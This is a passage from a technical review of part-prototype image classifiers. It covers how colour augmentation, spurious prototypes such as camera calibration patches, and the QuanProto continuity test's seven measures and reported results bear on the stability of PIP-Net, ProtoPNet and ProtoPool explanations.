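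PIP-Net already has a gap of this sort because its two views share their rotation. The alignment loss never compares an upright bird with a tilted one, so only the classification loss encourages tolerance to tilting. Nauta and Seifert describe an experiment in which cropping or rotating the test pictures made ProtoPNet match different prototypes, some from other classes, but did not change ProtoTree's path through its decision tree. *Tell me why* (2025) addresses the gap by training a network to match the same patch to the same prototype in two views that differ in both geometry and colour.

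Training a network on a type of change does not guarantee that it will tolerate that change at every strength. PIP-Net's augmentations include hue changes, yet the network lost much of its accuracy when Pach and colleagues tested it with rotated hues. TrivialAugment applies only one change at a time, so the two views usually don't differ in hue. The rotations in the test may also have been stronger than those in training. Anyone who follows Nauta and Seifert's recommendation needs to match the strength and frequency of the changes as well as their type.

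### When colour distinguishes the species

If a network had to give exactly the same result for a yellow belly and the same belly turned green, it could not use that colour difference to tell bird species apart.

Most of the evidence on this comes from *self-supervised* networks, which learn without labels by matching two views of a whole picture. A simple classifier then uses their features to recognise the classes. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) reports that stronger colour augmentation leaves less colour information in the features and lowers accuracy on flowers and food. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) finds that such networks become tolerant of the changes used in their training, and predicts that tolerance to colour changes will make them worse at classifying birds.

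*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) tested a milder alternative to standard colour augmentation, which can turn a bird any colour. Planckian jitter imitates only realistic changes of light, from yellowish (3,000 kelvin) to bluish (15,000 kelvin), with moderate changes of brightness and contrast. On CUB-200, the smaller predecessor of CUB, it gave 56.28% accuracy, compared with 54.52% for standard augmentation. Combining the features of two networks, one trained with each method, raised accuracy to 60.70%. Combining two networks trained with standard augmentation gave only 56.16%, so most of the gain came from the additional colour information rather than the larger number of features.

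Zini and colleagues also changed the light in the test pictures. The realistic version's accuracy stayed nearly constant between 4,000 and 14,000 kelvin, while the standard version's accuracy fell as the light moved away from white. These results are for accuracy, not explanations, but they support Nauta and Seifert's advice, since the augmentation that resembled real lighting kept more of the useful colour and gave more tolerance to changes of light.

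The effect of strong colour augmentation on accuracy depends on the images. On flower photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 30.00% with standard augmentation, 36.47% with no colour augmentation and 42.75% with Planckian jitter. At 224 by 224 pixels, standard augmentation reached 93.16% and Planckian jitter 90.29%. Zini and colleagues think that shape and texture are informative enough at the higher resolution for colour to add little.

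PIP-Net probably loses less colour information than these networks, because its main training uses labels and penalises it for confusing species that differ in colour. Its large drop in accuracy on images with altered hues also suggests that it still relied heavily on colour. Stronger hue augmentation might reduce that drop, but it would also make PIP-Net less able to use colour as evidence.

### Stable matches with the wrong thing

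A prototype can match across two views and still have nothing to do with the class. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained the network on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the photographs of benign lesions contain a brightly coloured patch for calibrating the camera, but none of those of malignant lesions do. The patch is easy to recognise in both views, so the alignment loss does not discourage a prototype for it. The network learned 43 prototypes related to these patches.

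The researchers then pasted such patches into pictures of malignant lesions, and the share that PIP-Net classified correctly fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. A harmless piece of coloured material could therefore have led to a missed cancer. A continuity test with small changes of brightness or noise would probably not have revealed this, because the patch would still be in every version of the picture.

The explanations revealed the reliance on calibration patches, unlike in the JPEG experiment with ProtoPNet, where the user saw only matching bird parts. A rectangle can mark a calibration patch, whereas compression affects the whole picture. When Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues set the weights of the patch prototypes to zero, accuracy on the altered malignant pictures rose to 65.7%, and accuracy on the full test set fell only from 94.1% to 93.5%.

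The same remedy worked less well on hip X-rays. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 responded only to a type of X-ray that the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Such patients often have a broken hip, so the type of X-ray had become a clue to the diagnosis. After the researchers disabled these prototypes, PIP-Net found no evidence for either diagnosis in roughly half of the X-rays of this type.

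## The QuanProto test: seven perturbations at once and seven measures

PIP-Net's training rewards agreement between altered views of a picture, but its designers did not measure how much its explanations change when a test picture is altered. Schlinge and colleagues measured this for PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool with one test. They change a test picture in seven ways at once, run the network on the original and the changed copy, and compare the two runs at several stages, from the similarity maps to the ranking of the classes. The test is part of QuanProto, their open-source Python library, which contains 22 measures for part-prototype networks, 13 of them new.

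The perturbations come from studies that tested them separately, with noise and compression taken from the 2021 ProtoPNet experiments and colour changes from the two early studies. The test then uses seven of the library's measures to describe what changed in the network. These measures cover more than any earlier test did, but some depend on how a network scales its scores, so comparisons between networks are less reliable than comparisons between versions of the same network.

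### The settings

All seven changes go into the same copy of the picture:

| Perturbation | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | +12.5% | a colour value of 100 becomes about 113 |
| Contrast | +12.5% | values move further from the picture's average grey |
| Saturation | +12.5% | colours move further from their own grey version |
| Hue | 0.05 | probably a turn of 18 degrees on the colour wheel |
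| Noise | 5% | probably random changes of about 13 levels out of 255 |
| JPEG compression | quality 90 | mild loss of fine detail |
| Blur | 3 × 3 kernel | each pixel mixes with its eight neighbours |

The individually small 12.5% increases in brightness, contrast and saturation build on each other. Suppose a yellow pixel has red 200, green 180 and blue 40, in a picture whose average grey is 100. With PyTorch's arithmetic, the brightness change makes these values 225, 203 and 45, the contrast change makes them 239, 214 and 37, and the saturation change makes them 244, 215 and 16. Red has risen by 22% and blue has fallen by 60%. The pixel is still yellow, but a person comparing the two pictures side by side would probably see the difference. In very light plumage, every value of 227 or more reaches the limit of 255 from the brightness change alone, so some detail is lost.

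Schlinge and colleagues do not give a unit for the hue setting. If it is a fraction of a full turn, as in PyTorch's function, the shift is 18 degrees. The original yellow pixel would then become a slightly greenish yellow (172, 200, 40). If the setting is in degrees, the change would be too small to see.

The "Noise 5%" setting is also ambiguous. A separate test of how well the drawn explanations cover the relevant pixels uses Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the 5% here probably means the same. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 levels out of 255, more than the limit of 8 levels in the crafted noise of 2021. If the noise is added to the rescaled values that pretrained networks usually receive, it is only about 3 levels. The setting could even mean that 5% of the pixels get random values.

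The paper doesn't state the order of the seven changes either. The order hardly matters for brightness, contrast and saturation, because PyTorch's arithmetic gives the same result in any order unless a value hits the limit of 0 or 255. It matters a lot for noise and blur. A blur that averages nine pixels equally reduces independent noise to a third of its strength, so noise of 13 levels shrinks to about 4 if the blur comes afterwards but stays at 13 if the blur comes first. The paper lists blur last, which would make the test fairly gentle, but the list may not give the order in which the changes are applied. Anyone repeating the test should take these details from the exact version of the code they run and publish them with the results.

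Applying all seven perturbations together needs only one extra run per picture, and pictures from a different camera tend to differ in several respects at once. However, a poor result can't be traced to a particular perturbation. If the prototype for a woodpecker's head loses a fifth of its score, the cause may be the hue shift, the noise, or a combination that does more harm than either would alone. Two changes can also partly cancel each other, as blur and noise do.

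The test also only makes pictures brighter, higher in contrast and more colourful, never darker, flatter or paler. A network that loses its matches in dim light could still do well on it.

### What the test compares

Schlinge and colleagues score only the five most active prototypes of each picture, because an explanation shows the user only a few. This makes sense for ProtoPNet, which computes 2,000 similarity scores for each bird picture. Averaging over all of them would include many prototypes that match nothing in the picture and that no user would look at.

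One of the restriction's two side effects is that a prototype with a high score and a weight near zero counts as much in this test as one that determined the prediction. A prototype's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by a weight, so a highly active prototype can have little influence.

The test also gives little weight to prototypes that newly enter the top five. Suppose the original five keep exactly the same scores and locations, but the prototype ranked sixth rises to first. The user now sees a new main reason for the answer. If the test follows only the five prototypes from the original picture, as the formulas suggest, it registers this change only as a drop of one place for each of them.

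Schlinge and colleagues leave QuanProto's two measures of the picture shown to the user, *visualization location change* (VLC) and *visualization activation change* (VAC), out of the continuity test because these measures assess the drawing method and not the prototype. However, their drawing method traces the score back through the whole backbone to the pixels, so the highlighted area could change even when the similarity map barely does, and the continuity test would not detect it.

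### A small example

The measures are easiest to follow on invented numbers. Suppose that a prototype has a similarity map of only four cells instead of the 49 in the actual test:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Changed picture | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The strongest match stays in the top left but becomes weaker, while the match beside it becomes stronger. Suppose also that there are three classes, with totals of 5, 3 and 1 for the original and 4, 3.5 and 1 for the changed picture. To rank the prototype, we need at least one competitor, so let a second prototype score 2.6 on both pictures. The seven measures then give:

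| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PLC, prototype location change | the cell with the strongest match | 0 |
| PALC, prototype activation location change | the area of strong matches | 0.50 |
| PSC, prototype similarity change | the similarity score | 0.20 |
| PAC, prototype activation change | all values in the map | 0.21 |
| PRC, prototype rank change | the prototype's place among all prototypes | 1 |
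| CAC, classification activation change | the class totals | 0.16 |
| CRC, classification rank change | the place of the predicted class | 0 |

Zero means no change in every case, and lower is better.

### Where the match is: PLC and PALC

PLC counts how many cells the maximum of the similarity map has moved:

PLC = rows moved + columns moved.

In the example the maximum stays in the top left, so PLC is 0. On a 7 by 7 grid the largest possible value is 12, between opposite corners. PLC is measured in cells, so values are comparable only between grids of the same size. Schlinge and colleagues use the 7 by 7 grid for all their networks, including PIP-Net, which originally used a much finer one.

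PLC detects when a prototype's best match jumps from a bird's head to its belly, which similarity scores alone would not show. It is just as high when the two matches were almost equal before the perturbation, even if the rest of the map hardly changes. A mean PLC of 0.5 could come from half of the prototypes moving to a neighbouring cell or from one in 24 crossing the whole grid.

PALC looks at the area of strong matches and not only at its highest point. It first rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, a step called *min-max normalisation*. It then keeps the cells above 0.5 and compares the two sets:

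PALC = 1 − (cells kept in both maps ÷ cells kept in at least one map).

The original map becomes 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, so only the top left cell remains. In the changed map, the range is 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, and the top right cell becomes (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 1.9 = 0.53, just above the threshold. One cell remains in both maps and two remain in at least one, so the PALC is 0.50.

The threshold makes this result fragile. If the top right cell had risen to 1.4 instead of 1.5, its rescaled value would have been 0.47 and PALC would have been 0. One cell has less effect on a real map with many strong cells. But a good prototype should match a single small part, which gives it few strong cells, so one cell crossing the threshold can change its PALC considerably.

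Rescaling also exaggerates changes in nearly flat maps. Suppose a prototype matches all four cells about equally, with values of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, and the perturbation moves the peak one cell to the right, giving 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50. Min-max normalisation stretches the difference of 0.02 to the full range from 0 to 1. PALC is then 1, the worst possible value, although no cell changed by more than 4% before rescaling. If a map is completely flat, its range is zero and the formula is undefined.

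Scoring only the five most active prototypes excludes many flat maps, because a prototype that is absent from the picture rarely ranks so high. It doesn't exclude prototypes with high values everywhere, such as one that responds to the photograph's overall colour. Reporting each map's range alongside PALC would show whether a high PALC score comes from a real shift.

### How strong the match is: PSC and PAC

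PSC is the relative change in the similarity score:

PSC = |score before − score after| ÷ score before.

In the example it is (3.0 − 2.4) ÷ 3.0 = 0.20. The vertical bars mean that a rise counts as much as a fall of the same size from the same original score. Because the measure divides by the original score, the reverse change, from 2.4 to 3.0, gives 0.25 instead of 0.20.

PAC applies a similar comparison to the whole map. For each cell it takes the smaller and the larger of the two values, and then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones:

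PAC = 1 − Σ min(before, after) ÷ Σ max(before, after).

The smaller values in the example are 2.4, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 4.4. The larger ones are 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 5.6. PAC is therefore 1 − 4.4 ÷ 5.6 = 0.21.

The four measures of the similarity map respond to different events. Starting from the same original map, other changes would give these results:

| What happens | Changed map | PLC | PALC | PSC | PAC |
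|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 2.4, 1.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Every match becomes half as strong | 1.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The match moves one cell at full strength | 1.0, 3.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Only the weaker matches grow | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

A test needs to report both PSC and locations to catch the moved match, which PSC misses, and the halved match, which locations miss. A high PAC is not always a problem. ProtoPNet's classifier receives only the maximum of the map, so the change in the last row would affect neither its answer nor the top of its explanation.

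It is somewhat unclear what PAC is supposed to measure. The formula compares the maps cell by cell, so a match that moves at full strength gives a high value, as in the third row. But Schlinge and colleagues also describe PAC as measuring changes in magnitude "irrespective of location". Their related measure for drawings, VAC, does this by sorting the values of both maps before comparing them. If PAC did the same, the moved match would score 0 instead of 0.57. The moved match can therefore be used to check which version a program uses, but the worked example can't, because it gives 0.21 either way.

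Like the activation change of Sacha and colleagues, PSC is hard to compare between networks that calculate their scores differently. This affects the test's comparison of ProtoPNet's logarithmic scores with PIP-Net's softmax shares. Suppose the squared distance between a patch and its prototype rises from 0.01 to 0.05. ProtoPNet's score falls from 4.61 to 3.04, a PSC of 0.34. Suppose another network turned the same distances into shares by applying a softmax to the negative squared distances of this prototype and one competitor, whose squared distance stays at 1. The share would fall from 0.729 to 0.721, a PSC of 0.01. This network would appear about thirty times as stable as ProtoPNet, although the features moved by the same amount in both.

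This shows only that a lower PSC need not mean steadier features. It can't be used to correct PIP-Net's results, because PIP-Net doesn't compute distances. A steadier score is still an advantage for the classifier, which uses only the scores. But the difference in PSC can't show whether that advantage comes from a network's training or from the shape of its scoring function.

ProtoPool adds another complication because it subtracts the map's average from its maximum. In the worked example both maps average 1.25, so ProtoPool's score would fall from 1.75 to 1.15, giving a PSC of 0.34 instead of 0.20 for the same maps. Schlinge and colleagues define PSC through the similarity score, which would include the subtraction, but they also describe it as the change in the maximum similarity, which would not. Comparing PSC between two ProtoPNets, such as one with augmentation and one without, avoids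 all of these problems.

### Whether the order and the answer change: PRC, CAC and CRC

PRC ranks all the network's prototypes by their scores and records how many places one of them has moved:

PRC = |rank after − rank before|.

The prototype in the example ranks first with a score of 3.0, then drops to second when its score falls to 2.4, below the competitor's 2.6, so PRC is 1. If ten competitors had scores between 2.4 and 3.0, the same loss would have given a PRC of 10. PRC therefore depends on how closely the scores are spaced, and it can be larger in a network with 2,000 prototypes than in one with about 200. Swaps between near-duplicate prototypes also count as much as swaps between distinct ones.

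On the other hand, ranks don't depend on the scale of the scores, and they determine which prototypes the user sees first. If all scores fall by 20%, PSC is 0.20 but PRC is 0, because the explanation still lists the same prototypes in the same order.

CAC uses the formula of PAC on the class totals:

CAC = 1 − Σ min(before, after) ÷ Σ max(before, after),

where the sums run over all classes. In the example the smaller totals are 4, 3 and 1, and the larger ones are 5, 3.5 and 1, so CAC is 1 − 8 ÷ 9.5 = 0.16.

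This formula works as intended only if no total is negative. If two classes have totals of 2 and −1 before the change and 1 and −2 after it, the smaller values for each class add up to −1 and the larger ones to 1, so CAC is 1 − (−1) ÷ 1 = 2, twice the supposed maximum. If the totals are −1 and −2 before and −2 and −3 after, CAC is about −0.67, which would look better than no change. If the larger values add up to zero, CAC is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

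This problem cannot affect PIP-Net, whose scores and weights are never negative, but it can affect ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. In the networks that Schlinge and colleagues trained on CUB, ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones, and ProtoPool had about one for every two. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs with several correct labels each, ProtoPNet had almost as many negative weights as positive ones. Negative weights do not always produce negative totals, and the paper does not report how often they did or describe any safeguard, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Before relying on CAC for these two networks, a user of the library should check whether the code includes such a safeguard and count the negative totals.

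Even with positive totals, CAC depends on the totals of classes the model doesn't predict. Suppose that the leading species out of 200 falls from 20 points to 15. CAC is 0.005 if the other 199 species stay at 5 points each, but 0.25 if they stay at zero. PIP-Net is closer to the second case by design, since a species' total stays near zero when none of its prototypes is present. It may therefore get a higher CAC than ProtoPNet when the winning species loses the same number of points.

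Adding 10 points to every class has a similar effect. The probabilities stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between totals. But the totals in the worked example become 15, 13 and 11 before the perturbation and 14, 13.5 and 11 after it, so CAC drops from 0.16 to 0.04.

Calculating CAC from the probabilities instead removes both the negative values and the effect of added points. In the worked example, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% before the change and 60%, 37% and 3% after it, which gives a CAC of 0.42. That seems a fairer description of a network that has gone from near certainty to a fairly close decision. The calculation would need adjusting for AwA2, where several labels can be correct at once.

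CRC records how far the predicted class has moved in the ranking of classes:

CRC = |rank after − rank before|.

The class that the network predicts for the original picture starts in first place, so CRC is the number of classes that overtake it. It is 0 exactly when the prediction stays the same. An average CRC of 0.1 could mean that 10% of the predictions changed and the original class fell to second place, or that 1% changed and the original class fell by ten places. The share of pictures with a CRC above 0 would be easier to interpret.

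That share matters for the other measures too, because continuity requires a similar explanation only when the predicted class stays the same. Schlinge and colleagues do not mention leaving out pictures whose predicted class changed, so their averages for PLC, PSC and the rest may include explanations that should have changed. Computing CRC already shows which pictures these are, so they could be separated without running the network again.

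The model's response can also change noticeably when the CRC is 0. In the worked example, the probability of the predicted class falls from 87% to 60% with no change in rank.

### The same names for different quantities

QuanProto takes three of its measures from the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues, which alters only the pixels outside a prototype's rectangle. It renames two of them and gives their old names to new measures:

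| Quantity | Name in the benchmark of Sacha and colleagues | Name in QuanProto |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the location of the rectangle shown to the user | PLC | VLC |
| Relative change in the similarity score | PAC | PSC |
| Distance that the maximum of the similarity map moves | none | PLC |
| Change in all values of the similarity map | none | PAC |
| Change in the prototype's rank | PRC | PRC |

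The confusion is easy to miss because the numbers can look alike. In the older benchmark, a PLC of 0.24 means that the old and new rectangles do not overlap in 24% of the area they cover together. In QuanProto, it means that the maximum moves by about a quarter of a cell on average.

The corresponding measures still differ in detail. Sacha and colleagues draw the rectangle around the top 10% of the enlarged similarity map, whereas QuanProto draws it around the top 5% of the map traced back to the pixels. Their PAC also keeps the sign of the change, so a 20% rise in one picture cancels a 20% fall in another, while PSC would record 0.20 for both.

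Rank change is the only measure that keeps its name, but its definition differs most. Sacha and colleagues count only prototypes from species other than the correct one. If three other woodpecker prototypes overtake a woodpecker's head prototype, the rank change is 0 by their definition and 3 by QuanProto's. QuanProto's newer definition suits continuity better, because such a reordering gives the user a different main reason for the same answer. The newer definition also works for networks whose species share prototypes.

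QuanProto itself uses some names for more than one purpose. When Schlinge and colleagues test *contrastivity*, here meaning whether prototypes differ from each other, they calculate PLC and PALC between the maps of two different prototypes on the same unaltered picture. High values are good in this test because they mean the prototypes match different parts of the bird. The paper distinguishes the two uses with subscripts, and a reader who overlooks them would mistake good results for bad ones and vice versa.

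*ProtoMask* (2025), which evaluates its networks with part of the library, also uses VLC to compare the drawings of different prototypes. Its VLC values therefore describe how the parts of one explanation differ and do not measure how an explanation changes when the picture is changed.

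## What the QuanProto test found for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net

Schlinge and colleagues ran the continuity test on ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, and PIP-Net was far more stable than the other two. On CUB, the seven perturbations moved a prototype's strongest match by an average of 0.05 cells in PIP-Net, 1.20 in ProtoPNet and 2.64 in ProtoPool. The study does not establish why PIP-Net was more stable, because it differs from the other networks in several ways at once. The study also cannot show how much photometric augmentation helps, because all three networks were trained with it.

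### The networks, the datasets and the training

Schlinge and colleagues chose these three networks because they differ in whether classes share prototypes and whether prototypes have their own vectors. They also tested a pruned ProtoPNet, which leaves out prototypes with no clear link to a single class.

All the networks used a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on ImageNet and a feature map of 7 by 7 cells. There were four datasets:

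- *CUB*, with every picture cropped to the bird.
- *Stanford Cars*, 16,185 pictures of 196 car models, also cropped.
- *NICO*, from which the researchers took 12,980 photographs of ten kinds of animal. They sorted the pictures by colour so that the backgrounds in the test set differed from those in training.
- *Animals with Attributes 2* (AwA2), 37,322 pictures of 50 kinds of animal. Here the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes.

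The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into four parts. They trained each network four times, each time holding back a different part to choose the best settings, and averaged the results. These are the accuracies:

| Network | CUB | Stanford Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.18% | 82.60% | 90.04% | 43.86% |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.12% | 81.77% | 90.19% | 40.61% |
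| ProtoPool | 67.33% | 83.25% | 89.89% | 46.33% |
| PIP-Net | 74.00% | 85.78% | 91.40% | 62.41% |

The values for AwA2 are probably low because a picture counted as correct only if all its attributes were right. The F1 score, which gives credit for individual attributes, was above 91% for every network.

The continuity values below come from the first version of Schlinge and colleagues' paper, from July 2025, in which they printed all the values. In later versions, including the November 2025 journal article, they show the values only as charts scaled across the networks, and they revised some of their interpretations.

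### The results on CUB

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet, pruned | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC, cells that the strongest match moved | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.64 | 0.05 |
| PALC, change in the area of strong matches | 34.4% | 34.2% | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| PSC, change in the similarity score | 16.9% | 17.0% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| PAC, change in the whole similarity map | 14.1% | 14.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% |
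| PRC, places that a prototype moved | 10.88 | 9.79 | 2.38 | 0.94 |
| CAC, change in the class totals | 6.4% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| CRC, places that the predicted class moved | 1.87 | 1.72 | 3.70 | 0.34 |

If the strongest match moved to a random cell every time, PLC would average about 4.6 on this grid. ProtoPool's 2.64 is more than half of that, which is large given that no part of the bird has moved in the image. ProtoPNet's 1.20 is about a quarter.

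Some of these changes may be legitimate, because an explanation should change when the predicted class does. Every changed prediction adds at least 1 to the sum behind CRC, so PIP-Net's average of 0.34 means that at most 34% of its predictions changed. The averages for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool are above 1, so they don't limit how many predictions could have changed. PIP-Net's more stable explanations may therefore come partly from more stable predictions.

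### Why PIP-Net's ranks moved when its scores hardly did

PIP-Net was also the most stable in location and score on the other three datasets:

| Dataset | Network | PLC | PALC | PSC | PRC | CAC | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | ProtoPNet | 0.79 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 9.77 | 5.8% | 0.58 |
| Stanford Cars | ProtoPool | 1.22 | 34.3% | 34.9% | 6.44 | 5.1% | 1.36 |
| Stanford Cars | PIP-Net | 0.01 | 0.8% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 5.7% | 0.13 |
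| NICO | ProtoPNet | 1.83 | 54.8% | 58.6% | 2.23 | 27.0% | 0.28 |
| NICO | ProtoPool | 1.43 | 31.4% | 51.7% | 1.02 | 16.4% | 0.36 |
| NICO | PIP-Net | 0.02 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.34 | 11.1% | 0.08 |
| AwA2 | ProtoPNet | 1.48 | 47.0% | 57.5% | 5.09 | 8.2% | – |
| AwA2 | ProtoPool | 2.43 | 22.4% | 10.1% | 1.45 | 4.0% | – |
| AwA2 | PIP-Net | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.34 | 3.8% | – |

Schlinge and colleagues called PIP-Net's rank stability near-perfect in the first version of the paper, but wrote in later versions that its ranks fluctuate. Both descriptions fit the numbers. PIP-Net's ranks shifted by about one place, which is small compared with ProtoPNet's shift of 10.88 on CUB, but surprisingly large given that PIP-Net's scores changed by half a percent or less.

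Their explanation is that PIP-Net's top five scores lie very close together, because the softmax keeps every score between 0 and 1. The shares in one cell add up to 1, but five prototypes can each take nearly all of a different cell, so all five scores can be just below 1. For example, if the scores are 0.998, 0.996, 0.995, 0.993 and 0.990, and the first falls by only 0.4%, to 0.994, it drops to third place. This change in order need not matter much to the user, because when scores are this similar, the weights decide which prototype adds the most points.

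The scaled charts can make these fluctuations look larger than they are. If a chart divides each rank change by the highest value among the networks, PIP-Net's 0.94 on CUB becomes 9% of the maximum, while its 1.34 on NICO becomes 60%. Most of that difference comes from ProtoPNet, whose rank change was much smaller on NICO than on CUB.

PIP-Net's class totals are harder to explain. On CUB they changed by 6.5%, about as much as the other networks' totals, although PIP-Net's top scores changed by only 0.5%. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that the classification layer amplifies small differences. PIP-Net's output formula, log(total² + 1), can amplify them, but it at most doubles a small relative change.

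The prototypes outside the top five are a more likely source. On an average CUB picture, 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score. A prototype with a moderate share is much easier to disturb than one with a share near 1. The test measures only the five highest scores, so it may capture the most stable part of PIP-Net's evidence and miss the prototypes that change the totals.

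### What pruning changed in ProtoPNet

Pruning reduced ProtoPNet's rank change from 10.88 to 9.79 places on CUB and from 9.77 to 8.20 on the car pictures. Schlinge and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning removed prototypes that were more sensitive to the perturbations. The classification did not become steadier, as CAC stayed practically the same on both datasets and CRC fell slightly on CUB but rose slightly on the cars.

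Pruning reduced the change in prototype rank by 10% on CUB and 16% on the cars, but about half of this gain could come from having fewer prototypes to rank. Pruning removed 5% of the prototypes on CUB and 9% on the cars, and in a shorter list the same change in score moves a prototype past fewer others. On CUB, the rank change also varied between training runs by far more than the gain, with standard deviations of 3.94 before pruning and 3.47 after. The remaining prototypes did not keep their scores or locations any better than before.

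ProtoPNet's top scores changed by 58.6% on NICO but by only 16.9% on CUB. Schlinge and colleagues infer that ProtoPNet relies on simpler features, such as colour, when the classes are easy to tell apart. The AwA2 results are evidence against this, because that task was the hardest of the four and the scores still changed by 57.5%. Cropping could also explain the difference, since the researchers cropped the bird and car pictures but not those in NICO or AwA2. *ProtoMask* reports that all but one of the models it compares became less accurate without cropping. The study can't separate the effect of cropping from that of the task.

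### Where ProtoPool did better, and where it did not

ProtoPool was more stable than ProtoPNet on every measure except the rank of the predicted class on NICO and the location of the strongest match on AwA2. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that sharing prototypes between classes can encourage more robust features under the right circumstances, and that training with several labels per image helped on AwA2.

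The rank changes on NICO are the fairest of these comparisons, because both networks had 50 prototypes there. ProtoPool's prototypes moved 1.02 places and ProtoPNet's moved 2.23. On CUB, ProtoPool had 205 prototypes and ProtoPNet had 2,000. ProtoPool's moved fewer places there (2.38, compared with 10.88), but they moved further as a share of the list's length (1.2%, compared with 0.5%).

On AwA2, ProtoPool's strongest match moved 2.43 cells, compared with 1.48 for ProtoPNet, but its area of strong matches changed less than half as much as ProtoPNet's. This would happen if a prototype matched a broad area almost evenly, because a small disturbance could then make a different cell the strongest match.

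ProtoPool's results on the car pictures vary too much to support firm conclusions. Its scores changed by an average of 34.9%, with a standard deviation of 41.0%. Three training runs at about 14% and one at about 96% would produce those figures, so a single bad run may account for most of the average.

### Stable matches, unstable drawings

The continuity test does not measure changes in the picture that the user sees, but Schlinge and colleagues measured these in a separate test on CUB. They added mild noise only outside the rectangle around a prototype's highlighted pixels. PIP-Net was again almost perfectly stable inside the network, where the strongest match moved 0.01 cells and its score changed by 0.03%. But the rectangles from before and after the noise was added differed in 43.5% of the area they covered together, compared with 42.8% for ProtoPNet and 44.9% for ProtoPool.

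PIP-Net's users would therefore have seen the rectangle change about as much as users of the other models. This is partly because the drawing method tends to highlight many small, scattered spots, and a single spot at the edge can stretch the rectangle a long way. The high values may exaggerate how different the drawings would look to a person, but they show that the drawing can change even when the match is stable.

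The drawings also cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that PIP-Net's stability comes from high-level features, such as parts of an object. On CUB, 60.4% of PIP-Net's highlighted area lay outside the bird, compared with 24.7% for ProtoPNet and 84.8% for ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues add in later versions of the paper that PIP-Net focused even more on the background in NICO and AwA2, where its prototypes' locations hardly moved. Background prototypes can be very stable, so these results alone don't show that the network recognised parts of the animals.

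### Lower accuracies and a coarser grid

ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate on the bird and car pictures than in their original papers. Schlinge and colleagues had expected lower accuracy, because they wanted to see which properties survive when training conditions are not ideal. They attribute the drop mainly to two things. First, they shortened the prototype vectors from 256 numbers to 128, because the longer ones gave unstable results in their set-up. Second, their training sets had unequal numbers of pictures per class, and they corrected for this in the classification loss but not in the cluster and separation terms. In the first version of the paper, they also mention that they tested on pictures not used to choose the best model, which is sounder but usually lowers accuracy slightly.

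The ProtoPNets in this comparison lost a few points of accuracy, but their more serious weakness was that their prototypes for CUB pointed in almost the same direction in feature space. The average cosine distance was 0.00 within a species and 0.01 between species. On a typical picture, 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth of the highest score. With so many prototypes responding at once, it isn't surprising that one of them moved 11 places. A ProtoPNet trained to have better separated prototypes might be considerably more stable, so these results don't necessarily apply to the design in general.

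PIP-Net reached 74.0% on CUB, 8 points less than Nauta and colleagues had obtained with the same backbone. *ProtoMask* reports almost the same value, 74.4%. Schlinge and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the feature map, which had 7 by 7 cells instead of 28 by 28. They chose the coarser grid because they considered a uniform size fairer, and because the original paper does not present the finer grid as a core part of the design.

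A uniform grid makes the location measures comparable but hides small movements. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart on the coarse grid and 8 on the fine one, so a match that moves 8 pixels would usually stay in the same coarse cell and count as unmoved. PIP-Net's near-zero values therefore can't be assumed to apply to the version its designers recommend.

### Possible sources of PIP-Net's lead

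Schlinge and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's stability to its training on pairs of altered views, with an alignment loss that rewards agreement between the two. That is plausible, but the softmax could produce much of the same stability, because it makes the scores of the strongest matches less sensitive to change. In ProtoPNet, the logarithmic score is most sensitive for those matches.

The location measures don't depend on the scale of the scores, so they are better evidence that PIP-Net is more stable, but they can't establish the cause either. When a prototype takes up nearly all of one cell and almost nothing of the others, no other cell comes close to its maximum score. This clear assignment may come from both the softmax and the alignment loss. *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification* (2024), which extends PIP-Net with prototypes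 for a patient's age, attributes the nearly all-or-nothing assignments to the two together. Separating their effects would require training PIP-Net with the softmax but without the alignment loss, which Schlinge and colleagues did not do.

PIP-Net also processed two altered copies of each picture at every training step, which exposed it to more of these changes. A fair test of the alignment loss would train the comparison network on the same two copies.

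### No network without photometric augmentation

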